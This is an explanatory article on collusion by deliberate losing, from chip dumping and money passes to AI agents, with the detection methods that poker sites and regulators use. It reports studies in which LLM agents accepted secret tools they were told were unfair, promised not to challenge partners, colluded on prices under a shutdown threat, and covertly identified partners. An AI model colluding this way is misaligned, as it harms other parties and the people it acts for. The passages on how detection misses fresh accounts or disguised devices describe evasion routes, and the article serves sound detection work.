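# Detecting collusion and hidden payments between AI agents that lose to each other on purpose

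## What a deliberate loss is and how it can carry a payment

A deliberate loss is a play, bid or trade that someone chooses because it loses to a particular other party. People use such losses to pass money, chips or contracts to each other while they appear to compete. Poker sites, futures exchanges and auction authorities try to detect these losses. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as betting, bidding or trading, on their own or on someone's behalf.

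In the simplest case, two friends, Ana and Ben, are the last players in a hand of online poker. Each has put $100 into the pot, the pile of chips that goes to the winner, and all the cards have been dealt. Ben has a worthless hand and bets another $100. Ana has a pair of kings, which would win. She can call, which means paying $100 to see Ben's cards, or fold and give up the pot. She folds, so Ben finishes the hand $100 ahead and Ana $100 behind. If she had called, she would have finished $200 ahead and Ben $200 behind, so her fold was worth $300 to him.

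Ana's fold could have been good poker, a mistake or a payment. She could not see Ben's cards, and calling would have cost her $100 for a chance at the $300 already in the middle, which makes sense only if she expects to win more than one time in four. If Ben usually bets like this with strong cards, folding a pair of kings is good poker. If he bluffs a lot, folding is a mistake, and a common one among timid players. If Ana owes Ben money and he has told her over the phone what he holds, the fold is a payment. The site's log contains both players' cards, every bet and the time of each action, and those entries could be identical in all three cases.

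Folding is a clumsy way to pay a debt, though. To hand over $1,000, Ana would have to fold several such hands or lose one very large pot, and luck in their other hands would keep changing the total. Each extra hand also gives an investigator another hand to count.

### The basic terms

In poker, *chip dumping* means losing chips to a chosen player on purpose. The Isle of Man Financial Intelligence Unit's *Online Gambling* (2025), a guide to warning signs for the gambling industry, illustrates it with an invented case. Two players in Europe keep entering the same online games as a third player in North Africa, make unwise decisions, and lose money to him. The sums are small, but the site's staff become suspicious because the losses always run in the same direction.

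In *soft play*, which is milder, a player avoids competing hard against a partner but doesn't hand over a set sum. For example, Ana has the better hand but does not raise, so Ben loses less than a stranger would have. In Replay Poker's *Poker Stories*, the operations manager of a free-to-play poker site says this can happen without any plan. Someone who has just paid for a friend's tournament entry may be reluctant to knock that friend out, because they might have to pay again.

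In auctions, a deliberate loss is called a *cover bid*, a bid meant to lose so that a chosen bidder wins. Suppose three roofing firms agree that one of them will get a school's contract for $500,000. The other two bid $540,000 and $565,000, and the school takes the lowest of the three offers. The losing firms give up a chance at this contract, and they may get their reward months later, when it is their turn to win.

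Financial markets add two more terms, which people often confuse. A *wash trade* creates the appearance of activity but leaves the combined position of those behind it unchanged. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, also specifies that such trades involve no market risk. For example, someone with two accounts sells from one to the other and buys back at the same price. A *money pass* is a series of prearranged trades in which one account loses so that another gains. Typically, one trader buys from the other at a high price and sells back at a lower one, according to the trade news site Finance Magnates.

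### Fake activity and fake competition

For example, two accounts, A and B, might trade 100 units of a contract back and forth when its fair price is $50.

| | Wash trade | Money pass |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | A buys 100 units from B at $50 | A buys 100 units from B at $51 |
| Second trade | A sells them back at $50 | A sells them back at $50 |
| Units traded | 200 | 200 |
| Change in A's cash | none | −$100 |
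| Change in B's cash | none | +$100 |

In both cases, the accounts end with the holdings they started with and the market's volume figure rises by 200 units, so the only difference is in the cash. The wash trade fakes activity without moving anything between owners. The money pass moves $100 from one account to the other under the appearance of competition, but a real opponent would not have sold at $51 and bought back at $50 so reliably. Chip dumping belongs with the money pass because it also moves value and passes the transfer off as the result of a contest that never took place.

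Wash trades and money passes leave different traces. A wash trader wants trading volume rather than a profit or loss, so investigators look for trades that cancel out. A money pass leaves one party with a net gain and the other with a net loss, so a search for trades that cancel out exactly can miss it. A search for losing parties can likewise miss a wash trade at a steady price, because neither side loses.

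A futures case shows how lopsided the results can get. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Illinois Orders Matthew J. Marcus and His California Company* (2016), Marcus had the password to a Canadian law firm's trading account and used it to trade against his own company's account. Over seven trading days in early 2014, he made 1,248 prearranged trades and moved $390,000 from the law firm to the company. The average was $312.50 a trade, and a single loss of that size would not look strange. But in the vast majority of cases where he opened and closed a position, the law firm lost and his company gained. Marcus chose eight thinly traded products and entered matching orders almost simultaneously, so that hardly anyone else could take the other side.

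Wash traders also need matching orders, which is one reason wash trades and money passes are hard to separate in practice. Exchanges sometimes punish money passes under their wash-trade rules. *CBOT Bans Trader For Prohibited Wash Trades* (2020), a note by the law firm Cadwalader, reports that the Chicago Board of Trade fined and permanently banned a trader who had used money passes in corn, soybean and wheat futures to shift equity between accounts. For someone building a detector, the legal label matters less than whether anyone ended up richer.

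If one person owns both A and B, however, the $100 in the table has only moved between that person's own accounts, and the money pass has paid nobody. CME Group's *Wash Trades*, a training page from the company that runs the Chicago futures exchanges, therefore treats a matched purchase and sale as a wash only if the accounts share an owner, wholly or in part. Trading data alone is often not enough to establish whether they do.

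The Isle of Man guide describes an in-between case from gambling, in which two accomplices at roulette each bet £200, one on red and the other on black. Unless the ball lands on zero, one wins what the other loses, and the pair still has £400, which it can now present as winnings. This can disguise where the money came from, but it is a poor way to pay a particular person because the wheel determines which of them wins. A loss can carry a payment only if its recipient is chosen.

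Paying another agent by losing on purpose differs from *price collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high together. In price collusion, the customers supply the money, and the sellers need not pay each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, cites the German gasoline market. Stations there began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, and researchers found that adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. An investigator of that case studies margins. A record of who lost to whom would not help, because no station lost to another. Cover bids fall into both categories, because they are deliberate losses that also keep the price up for the buyer.

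### Collusion, and cheating by the rules

*Collusion* here means secret cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others or against the rules. Cheating means breaking a particular set of rules, so a lone player who marks the cards cheats without colluding. Two friends who pass chips to settle a private debt may harm nobody at the table and still break the site's rules. Replay Poker's manager often saw players do this because they found it easier to lose chips to a friend than to withdraw the money, send it and have the friend deposit it.

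Rulebooks also disagree about deals over prize money, which the World Series of Poker officially forbids and most other major live tours allow, according to Card Player. Penalties also vary with the conduct. Under a standard tournament rule reproduced in *Etiquette* (Devereux, 2025), players are penalized for soft play, possibly by forfeiting chips, and disqualified for chip dumping.

The gap may be even wider for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and note that existing law may not yet cover some forms of it. Someone must therefore decide which cooperation is unwanted before a detector can look for it. For example, two purchasing agents that belong to one company might be right to go easy on each other in a negotiation, but if they worked for rival companies, the same behavior would betray at least one of the companies.

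### Screening and proof

*Screening* ranks cases for investigation, while *proof* establishes that a particular party did what it is suspected of. A good screen can still flag innocent parties (false positives), which is acceptable to investigators as long as nobody treats the ranking as proof.

In the 2025 World Series of Poker's "Millionaire Maker", which drew 11,996 entrants, the winner came back from a 9-to-1 chip deficit against the last opponent. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Did players collude at WSOP final table to collect $1M bonus?* (2025) reported that people on social media accused the runner-up of dumping chips (losing them on purpose), and that two commentators on the broadcast were also skeptical. The headline suggests a possible motive, a $1 million bonus.

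The comeback itself is weak evidence. If neither player has an edge, a player's chance of winning all the chips equals that player's share of them, here one in ten, so about one such match in ten would end this way honestly. The suspicion had to rest on how the players played particular hands. After investigating, the organizers recognized no winner, awarded no bracelet and split the remaining prize money between the two, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP nullifies result of ‘Millionaire Maker’ event after investigation* (2025). In their statement, they cited the integrity of the game and the tournament rules but did not say that anyone had dumped chips.

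Tournament organizers can act on that basis. Under the first rule of the Poker TDA (2026), a trade association that publishes standard tournament rules, fairness can override the technical rules in unusual circumstances, and the floor staff's decisions are final. A regulator usually has to show more. In the Marcus case, the lopsided losses would have justified opening an investigation, but the stronger evidence was that one man had entered the orders on both sides.

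CME Group's page similarly splits its test for wash trades into result and intent. The result is visible in the trades, which involve the same instrument, the same or a similar price, and related accounts. Showing intent requires further evidence, such as evidence that the parties arranged the trades beforehand or structured them so that they knew or should have known what the result would be. Screening relies mostly on results, but proof requires showing intent or something close to it. This is difficult with AI agents because, as Hammond and colleagues note, it can be hard to ascribe any intent to simpler systems such as trading algorithms.

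### Why people lose on purpose

Money laundering is the motive that regulators write about most. The Basel Institute on Governance (2022), an anti-corruption organization, describes criminals who bring dirty money into a casino and lose it at poker to an accomplice at the same table. Replay Poker's manager says that collusion staff at real-money sites spend most of their time checking accounts that request withdrawals. The typical fraudster funds one account with stolen credit cards, loses the money to a second account, and withdraws it from there. In *The 2026 money laundering and terrorist financing risks* (2026), the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, gives collusion and transfers between customers in online poker its top score for both likelihood and impact. The Isle of Man unit says that deliberate losses can also pay for criminal services and move money across borders outside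 the banking system.

Bonus abuse is a pettier use of deliberate losses. Some poker rooms pay new customers a bonus once they have played enough to qualify. IDnow's *Chip dumping*, an explainer from a company that sells identity checks, describes people who sign up for the offer and "lose" the money to another account of their own. This meets the playing requirement without any real play, and the poker room pays the bonus.

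In tournaments, the chips themselves are valuable. Poker King's *Definition of Chip Dumping* gives the hypothetical example of a player who pays the entry fees for himself and four others, who agree to lose their chips to him whenever they share a table. This lets him build a large stack without risking it against real opponents.

The loser does not always agree to lose. In one order, the CFTC found that a person trading for a firm called Foremost had made at least 45 unauthorized round trips (a purchase and a matching sale) between accounts that person controlled, which cost a customer more than $100,000. From outside, these trades look much like a money pass between willing partners. But the losing side is a victim, and a detector that treats both accounts as suspects will wrongly flag the victim.

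That last motive matters more with AI agents because they act with other people's money. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases if the user connects the right accounts. Since December 2026, they have been open to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Some actions require the user's consent. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television has dropped in price and starts a refund request once the user approves.

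That kind of approval guards well against an open transfer, but less well against a bad price. An agent that can buy can also overpay, and the user who approves the purchase sees only a slightly expensive television, just as a deliberate loss on the poker site looks like a timid fold. Nobody would have to design such an arrangement. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems can come to collude without their developers intending it, simply by learning that collusion is profitable.

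## Whether AI agents can coordinate by losing to each other

For one AI agent to pay another by losing, the two have to complete four steps. They recognize each other as partners, they choose an occasion, one loses, and then they share the gain or the winner repays the loser in some other way.

Ana and Ben can easily recognize each other because they know each other's usernames. Two agents may see each other only as account numbers among dozens of strangers. Their owner can tell them whom to look for, or they can exchange messages. Otherwise they have to signal through their play, for example with a bet of an odd size, which can be expensive because every bet also counts in the game. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018), which studies learning programs in a winner-take-all tournament, calls this implicit communication. The partner must also be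 willing to collude. An agent that signals to an honest stranger wastes a move and may reveal that it is trying to collude.

An agent choosing when to lose on purpose needs a rough idea of how much it would lose, how odd the loss would look and whether anyone other than its partner could benefit from it. At a poker table, it might wait until everyone except its partner has folded. In an auction, it needs to choose a contract that its partner can carry out.

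To lose on purpose, an agent built to win has to pick a move it rates as worse than another. It needs a reason to do so, such as an instruction from its owner or an expectation of getting more back later.

Repayment is hard if the agents have different owners. The loser loses money first, and the winner could keep it. To take turns losing, both agents must track who owes what, possibly over many sessions, and no court will enforce the debt. If one person owns both accounts, no repayment is needed because that person already has the money.

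### What a transfer costs

If two players each put 100 into a pot and the house takes 5% of it, the house keeps 10 of the 200 and the winner collects 190. The loser is down 100 but the winner is up only 90, so the 5% fee takes 10% of the payment. This is because the house also charges the fee on the winner's own stake.

Sending the money back incurs a second fee. If the second player now stakes the 90 they won and loses it on purpose, the pot holds 180, the house keeps 9 and the first player gains 81. Over the two games, the first player loses 19, the second breaks even and the house collects 19.

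Two agents that take turns losing equal amounts therefore both lose money to the fee. A deliberate loss is worthwhile only if something outside the pot makes up for the fee. The chips might be worth more to the winner than to the loser, as in a tournament where only first place earns a prize. The loser might be buying a favor, or the money might belong to someone else, such as a user who has told the agent to shop for them.

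An outsider can also collect the money that an agent loses on purpose. An agent that offers something on an open market for 100 less than it is worth loses 100 no matter who buys it. If a stranger buys first one time in five, the partner receives an average of 80 for every 100 lost, before any fees. Marcus limited this risk in the futures case by using thinly traded products and placing the orders at nearly the same time. These precautions help an investigator, because honest traders have little reason to prefer a market where hardly anyone is trading.

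### The prisoner's dilemma tournaments of 2004 and 2005

More than twenty years ago, computer programs were losing to each other on purpose in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game played without money. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the tournaments that Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organized in 2004 and 2005, each player scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. In the *iterated* version, the same two players play the game many times and can react to each other's past moves.

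Over a game of 200 turns, two programs that always cooperate score 600 each. If one always cooperates while the other always defects, they score 0 and 1,000. The pair gives up 200 points in total, a loss much like the house's fee, but the defector gets a score that no honest program could reach against a sensible opponent.

A team from the University of Southampton won a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament by having some of its programs lose to others on purpose. The tournament marked the 20th anniversary of a famous competition run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reported that the team displaced the game's long-term winner, tit-for-tat, a simple program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The blog post *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) reproduces press coverage in which Nick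 Jennings, a professor on the team, explained the method. Southampton entered 60 programs, each of which opened each game with a known series of five to ten moves. When two of them recognized each other, they took up "master and slave" roles, and one sacrificed itself so that the other could win repeatedly.

The programs could recognize each other only by their opening moves, because the rules allowed no outside communication, according to the university's announcement (Lewis, 2004). The team designed those moves using coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably over unreliable channels. Reliability mattered in a second league, where a program sometimes received a false report of its opponent's last move. The team's later paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), describes the same prearranged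 opening in that noisy setting.

*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by two rivals, Slany and Kienreich, gives the fullest account of the results. Southampton's programs took the top three places in a field of 223, and the best of them scored 117,057 points. The best program outside the group scored 100,611, about 14% less. Slany and Kienreich count 112 entries from Southampton's group, compared with Jennings's figure of 60, but they were not sure that all 112 worked together.

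Slany and Kienreich had entered their own team, the CosaNostra, in which a number of "Hitmen" lose to one "Godfather". The players recognize each other by their moves. The Godfather opens with cooperation and the Hitman with defection. The Godfather then uses its next two moves to signal whether they will repeat the check after 8, 15, 19 or 26 turns. Until then, the Godfather defects every time and the Hitman cooperates. If either sees a wrong move, it treats the opponent as a stranger. Against a stranger, the Godfather plays a good ordinary strategy, while the Hitman defects for the rest of the game to lower the stranger's score.

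The checks are repeated because an outside program that happened to open like a Godfather could otherwise collect a Hitman's points for the whole game. The Godfather gives up only 5 to 9 points per check, out of a possible 130 in the longest interval. In 2005, the Godfather won the main league of 192 programs with the help of 20 Hitmen.

A chosen winner doesn't even have to play very well. Suppose *n* programs take part and *m* of them always lose to the chosen winner, which averages *B* points a turn against everyone else. The best honest program averages *A* against everyone. In Slany and Kienreich's simplified model, the chosen winner comes out ahead if

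*B*(*n* − *m*) + 5*m* > *An*, or equivalently *m* > *n*(*A* − *B*)/(5 − *B*).

Suppose there are 200 programs, an honest one averages 3 points a turn, and the chosen winner would average only 2.8 without help. The winner then needs 19 losers to outscore the honest program. If the losers also defect against everyone else, the honest program gets only 1 point a turn from each of them, and 10 losers are enough.

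These programs recognized their partners and lost on purpose, but people had written every step in advance. The programs hardly had to choose when to lose, since they could start as soon as they recognized a partner. They didn't need to be repaid either, because a Hitman did not need points and its programmers wanted a single winner.

### Can anyone detect it?

Slany and Kienreich conclude that collusion of this kind is "essentially undetectable". Part of their evidence is a trick they played on the organizers. In 2004, they entered another pair of colluding programs under the name of Constantin Ionescu, an invented student who wrote from a free Romanian email account and made deliberate typing mistakes. The organizers apparently noticed nothing, and one of the two programs came fifth in the main league a year later. But the organizers had announced that cooperating programs were welcome,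 so they had little reason to look for collusion. The trick shows only that a false name can fool people who aren't checking.

Slany and Kienreich mistakenly suspected collusion in a 2005 league that accepted only one program per team, in order to keep groups out. Their entry, OmegaTitForTat, finished 1.2% behind a program called APavlov, and several programs at the bottom of the table scored worse than one that chose its moves at random. After a short opening exchange, two of these low scorers kept cooperating with APavlov while it repeatedly defected, as a Hitman would for its Godfather.

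The same two programs did this for OmegaTitForTat as well, and Slany and Kienreich, who wrote it, knew they had arranged nothing. Both leading programs contained routines for restoring cooperation after a misunderstanding, and those moves had apparently triggered the losers' behavior by accident. If the two losers really were somebody's Hitmen, they had given strangers the wins meant for their partner. Slany and Kienreich eventually decided that APavlov was most likely innocent.

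The episode shows that whoever benefits from a suspicious series of losses may know nothing about it. Slany and Kienreich could spot the two losers from the score table and the moves because the prisoner's dilemma has no hidden cards or luck, and a program that keeps cooperating with a constant defector is certain to score nothing. They could not establish whether anyone had made an agreement. Finding deliberate losers and proving an agreement are both harder in poker, where a fold that loses money may still be the right play.

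Slany and Kienreich also prove that no detector can always tell whether two players will produce the suspicious pattern, in which one defects while the other cooperates. The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the *halting problem*, which showed that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Slany and Kienreich take an arbitrary program and build two players around it. One player always cooperates, while the other runs the program first and starts to play only if it stops. This second player then cooperates for a set number of turns and defects for a set number. The pair produces the pattern only if the program stops, so a detector that could always predict the pattern would solve the halting problem.

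The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on a real tournament because it depends on players that may compute forever before they make a move. An organizer can set a time limit and a fixed number of turns, then run the two programs against each other, many times if they use random numbers. The proof also rules out only a detector that is right about every conceivable pair, which no investigator expects. It deals with a pattern of moves rather than an agreement. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that their definition would count a program that always defects and one that always cooperates as colluding, even if two strangers had written them.

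### Language models in Liar's Bar

The tournament programs followed a script. Large language models (LLMs), which power most of today's AI agents, take instructions in ordinary language and choose their own moves, so they might agree to help each other without anyone programming the details. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested this with a bluffing game called Liar's Bar.

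Four agents each receive five cards, and one card, such as the king, is the target. On its turn, an agent puts one to three cards face down and claims they are all kings. Only the next player may challenge the claim. A caught bluffer or a mistaken challenger fires a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers. Players score points by catching a bluff, letting an honest play pass, getting rid of all their cards unchallenged or surviving to the end.

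Zeng and Rudzicz offered one agent a secret tool that it could share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private messaging channel or a source of secret hints to both partners about how to play. They told the agent that the tool was unfair to the other players. The partner received a separate invitation, and the tool worked only if both accepted.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the messaging channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer, but their refusals depended on the wording. When the description was neutral and did not mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the messaging channel every time and the hints in 49% of trials. Four newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) also accepted every neutral offer of the channel, as long as the prompt did not mention an outside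 evaluator.

An alliance required both agents to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint tool every time but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz ran the games on four small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current leading systems. They ran sequences of 50 games, introduced a tool at game 20 and repeated each sequence three times. The table gives averages before and after game 20. In the comparison runs, no model received a tool.

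| | Messaging channel | Secret hints | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' challenge rate | 97.6% → 30.7% | 85.0% → 49.5% | 96.1% → 96.2% |
| Partners' score per game | 10.33 → 31.80 | 11.88 → 21.89 | 8.36 → 8.65 |
| Outsiders' score per game | 2.99 → 3.06 | 2.36 → 3.08 | 3.90 → 3.89 |

Zeng and Rudzicz do not split the fall from 97.6% to 30.7% by opponent, so it does not show which players the two partners challenged less. The seating gives a rough check. While three or four players remain, at least one partner sits directly after an outsider, so if the partners had spared only each other, their combined rate should have stayed near 50%. It could drop further once both outsiders were out of the game. The result therefore fits a pact between two players who often reached the end together, but it also fits a pair that had become more lenient with everyone.

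The agents' messages are evidence of the pact. Zeng and Rudzicz searched 1,869 of them for set phrases and found a promise not to challenge in 73.7%. In 79.6%, the sender revealed its own cards. They write that no prompt asked for these promises, but the invitation to share the hint tool made never challenging the other agent's plays a condition of accepting. They say the invitation to the messaging channel followed the same template, so at least one agent in each pair had probably read the idea before making the promise.

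Even if the partners did spare each other, this was soft play rather than a transfer of points. Both partners' scores rose, and the outsiders' scores hardly changed after the tool arrived, so the extra points came from the scoring rule, which creates points for certain plays instead of taking them from another player.

Letting a partner's bluff pass may not have been a sacrifice. The partners bluffed in about half of their plays. At that rate, letting a play pass earns about 1 point on average, because it gains 2 points whenever the play was honest. Challenging earns about half a point, because it gains 2 points if the play was a bluff but loses at least 1 if it was honest. These averages leave out the later benefit of knocking an opponent out. Still, agents that had been challenging nearly every play may have gained just by challenging less.

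The nearest thing to a deliberate loss appears in the wording of the secret hints and the agents' messages. Both partners received hints to consider "sacrificial plays" if these would guarantee the other's victory. In the messaging condition, one agent wrote that it was "ready to sacrifice myself" for the alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz did not measure whether any agent actually sacrificed itself.

In their other test environment, Cleanup, agents gather apples and can freeze each other for a few turns. With the messaging channel, the outsiders' average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32, while the partners' scores did not rise significantly. Partners sometimes ignored apples within reach to freeze an outsider, so they gave up reward to hurt a rival rather than to pass it to each other.

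### Sellers in a double auction

Markets are a more natural setting for payments, because an agent that accepts a bad price gives money to the agent it trades with. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. In a double auction, buyers post bids while sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so a price of $90 split the gain evenly. The market ran for 30 rounds, and each agent could trade one lot per round.

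The sellers could send each other messages in ten sessions and could not in another ten. Their written reasoning showed more signs of coordination when they could, according to a language model that scored it. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap ($88.06 to $92.87 and $86.18 to $89.69), so this is weak evidence that messages raised prices. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, averaging about $451 compared with $613 without, though the second figure varied widely between sessions.

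Pressure had a clearer effect on prices. When the prompt included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. An overseer that could read the sellers' messages and restrict them brought the average down to $86.24. With both in place, it was $96.16, so the threat outweighed the overseer's effect.

All of this is price collusion. A deliberate loss in this market would be a seller keeping its ask high so that a particular other seller gets the sale, perhaps in return for the next one. Agrawal and colleagues measured average asks, how much the asks differed from each other, trade prices and total profit. Those figures can't distinguish a seller that stood aside for another from one that asked too much. To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether the same sellers kept giving way to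 each other and whether the favors evened out.

The same limit applies to a common warning about AI in financial markets. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper on AI-powered trading by Dou, Goldstein and Ji as evidence that learning algorithms can coordinate without communicating and earn more than they would in a competitive market. Traders can do this by all trading less aggressively, without any of them losing to another.

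### Which of the four steps agents have taken

Language models can find a partner in public. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents were assigned to identify each other during an ordinary group discussion. They succeeded in 70% of three-agent trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Outside the laboratory, Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) describes agents sharing answers to their assigned tasks on a public wiki. The researchers believe OpenAI was running the agents, but the report doesn't mention any deliberate losses.

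| Step | Tournament programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the partner | Yes, through opening moves that their authors had planned | Yes, when researchers assigned the role; in Liar's Bar, the agents chose a partner by name |
| Choosing the occasion | Barely necessary, because they could lose in every game they played together | Not tested separately |
| Losing | Yes, as their authors had programmed | Soft play in Liar's Bar, with a secret tool; no measured sacrifice |
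| Sharing the gain or repaying | Not necessary, because the authors wanted one winner | Not shown |

The wiki is the only case here in which agents appear to have started cooperating without anyone assigning them the role or giving them a tool for it. But an agent that loses on purpose gives up its whole stake, whereas sharing an answer takes almost nothing from the sender. Researchers have also trained poker strategies to collude, but the training rewarded collusion.

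Repayment is the largest gap in the evidence. In Liar's Bar both partners gained at once, so neither had to trust the other to return a favor. A direct test would give two agents separate balances, charge a fee on every pot, and let them play many rounds without suggesting that they help each other. If one agent lost to the other at a cost, and the other later lost back or repaid it in some other way, the agents would have completed all four steps themselves. If one owner controls both agents, a single instruction can replace recognition and repayment, so the agents only have to pick a moment and lose.

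## How poker sites look for chip dumping

Poker sites often deal with one person who owns two accounts. In the fraud that Replay Poker's manager describes, a thief loses stolen money from one account to the other and then withdraws it. Suppose the thief uses a stolen credit card to deposit $1,000 into an account called Crow, deposits $100 into another called Finch, and seats both at an empty table with two seats.

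A poker player can't win more from an opponent than the player has staked, so Finch can't take the whole $1,000 in one hand. If the site charges 5% of every pot, the transfer takes four large pots.

| Pot | Each account stakes | Site's fee | Crow's balance | Finch's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $1,000 | $100 |
| 1 | $100 | $10 | $900 | $190 |
| 2 | $190 | $19 | $710 | $361 |
| 3 | $361 | $36.10 | $349 | $685.90 |
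| 4 | $349 | $34.90 | $0 | $1,000 |

The thief can see both hands, so there is no risk. When all the cards are out and Finch is ahead, Finch bets and Crow calls. When Crow is ahead, neither bets and the pot stays tiny (these pots are not listed in the table). An hour later, Finch asks to withdraw $1,000.

Sending the money directly would be easier, but sites may not allow it. *Internet and Mobile Gaming*, an earlier version of the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's rules, barred operators from letting players transfer funds to each other. If a player had deposited by card, the player's withdrawals also had to go back to that card first, up to the amount deposited. Chip dumping gets around these rules because the stolen money reaches Finch as winnings, so at most $100 has to go back to Finch's own card.

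### What the site can see

Other players can see little evidence of chip dumping. They know their own hole cards (the private cards) and any that an opponent shows at the end of the hand. PartyPoker's customers can download only their own hands, a day later and without their opponents' names, according to *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?*, an article based on an interview with Juha Pasanen, the site's head of game integrity. The site has everyone's cards, including folded hands, and can connect them with records from outside the game.

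| Record | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every hand, with all hole cards | Whether Crow folded a winning hand or called with a losing one | Whether Crow meant to lose |
| Seating | How often the two accounts meet, and who else was at the table | Whether they arranged to meet |
| Devices and addresses | Whether both accounts use the same phone, computer or home | Whether that means one person or two roommates |
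| Payments | Which card paid for the chips, and where the winnings go | Whether the cardholder agreed |
| Identity checks | The name on each account | Who is actually playing |

Regulators require sites to keep some of these records. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 11*, the British technical standard on collusion, requires sites to keep a record of "relevant activities". Its guidance suggests recording who played at which table, how much each account won from and lost to others, and every individual bet. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Operation of Interactive Gaming* (2024) requires sites to record the state or foreign jurisdiction where a player is logged in.

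Names are the easiest of these records to fake. According to the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Exclusion List* (2026), one man created nine accounts on an online gambling platform using other people's personal information. He would have looked like nine customers by name alone, but device records could have linked the accounts if he had used one phone for all of them.

### The usual signals

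PartyPoker's in-house tool analyzes every hand and flags suspicious ones for staff. RedStar Poker describes software that compares a player's betting with the strength of their hand and with what others at the table did. Sumsub's *Chip Dumping* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells identity checks, lists common warning signs and notes that none of them is proof by itself.

A one-way flow of chips is the simplest sign to compute. If Crow has lost *a* dollars to Finch and won *b* dollars back, one possible measure is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). It is 0 if the losses cancel out and 1 if all the money went from Crow to Finch, as it did in the four large pots. But if each pot were a coin toss, Crow would lose all four one time in sixteen, so this must happen to honest players often. Losing twenty in a row would happen about one time in a million between equal players, but a strong player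 can keep beating a weak one for a long time.

The cards give a better idea of what happened. Suppose the pot holds $200, Finch bets $2 and Crow folds a full house, a very strong hand. Calling would have cost $2 for a chance at $202, which makes sense if Crow expects to win at least one time in a hundred. Ana's fold in the first example was defensible unless she expected to win more than one time in four. Crow's fold is almost impossible to defend as a poker decision, but Crow may not have chosen to fold. Under the rules for online games in the New Jersey Administrative Code, the software eventually acts for a player who disconnects during a hand.

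A hopeless call is harder to blame on a bad connection, because poker software usually checks or folds for an absent player. If Crow calls $349 with a seven and a two that match nothing on the table, it loses to nearly every hand, including most bluffs. But frustrated beginners make such calls too. And if Replay Poker's manager is right that cheats are usually terrible players, even a cheat could make one by mistake, so a single call is weak evidence of chip dumping.

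Sumsub suggests comparing the suspicious plays with the loser's own history. Someone who makes hopeless calls against everybody is probably just bad at poker. This doesn't help with Crow, though, because the thief opened the account that day.

Checking for repeated meetings between players works better for catching friends who regularly settle debts at the table than for catching a thief who needs only one session. The site also has to consider how many tables were available. Two regulars who play for very high stakes may meet every night because only one table is running at those stakes.

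Shared devices and addresses can link accounts that have never played each other before. Under the British guidance, sites should look for players from the same address at the same table. But roommates share an address and are also likely to play together, so the two signals combined are weaker evidence of collusion than they seem. Accounts that don't share devices may still be colluding, because operators of large bot farms (collections of automated accounts) disguise their devices and route their traffic through home internet connections, according to Sumsub.

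The last signal is a withdrawal soon after the gain. Many honest players cash out after a good night, but Finch's request looks worse because nearly all of the money came from one opponent, who had made a card deposit a few hours earlier and then lost all of it.

### Review, freezing and the decision

Once the software has flagged Crow and Finch, a person has to look at the hands. PartyPoker employs former professional players and data analysts, and specialists in each form of poker do the reviews. A specialist can ask whether Crow's calls made sense for someone who couldn't see Finch's cards.

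A complaint from another player can also start a review. British guidance says operators should investigate complaints about cheating, and New Jersey requires operators to give players a way to report it. But nobody else sat at Crow and Finch's table or lost money to them, so only the owner of the stolen card is likely to complain.

When PartyPoker suspects that a player is getting advice from software during hands, it may ask for a video or have the player come to its office. It once sent two employees to a player's house for a week so that one was present whenever he played. Staff then compare the observed hands with the player's earlier ones. This wouldn't work nearly as well against chip dumping, because a suspect can stop losing on purpose while someone is watching.

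Collusion staff concentrate on accounts that request withdrawals, because a site may never recover money it has paid out. Under the earlier New Jersey rules, an operator with evidence of illegal activity or a breach of its terms could suspend the account. The holder of a suspended account could not play, deposit or withdraw. The operator had to notify the holder and could not remove money from the account without the regulator's approval.

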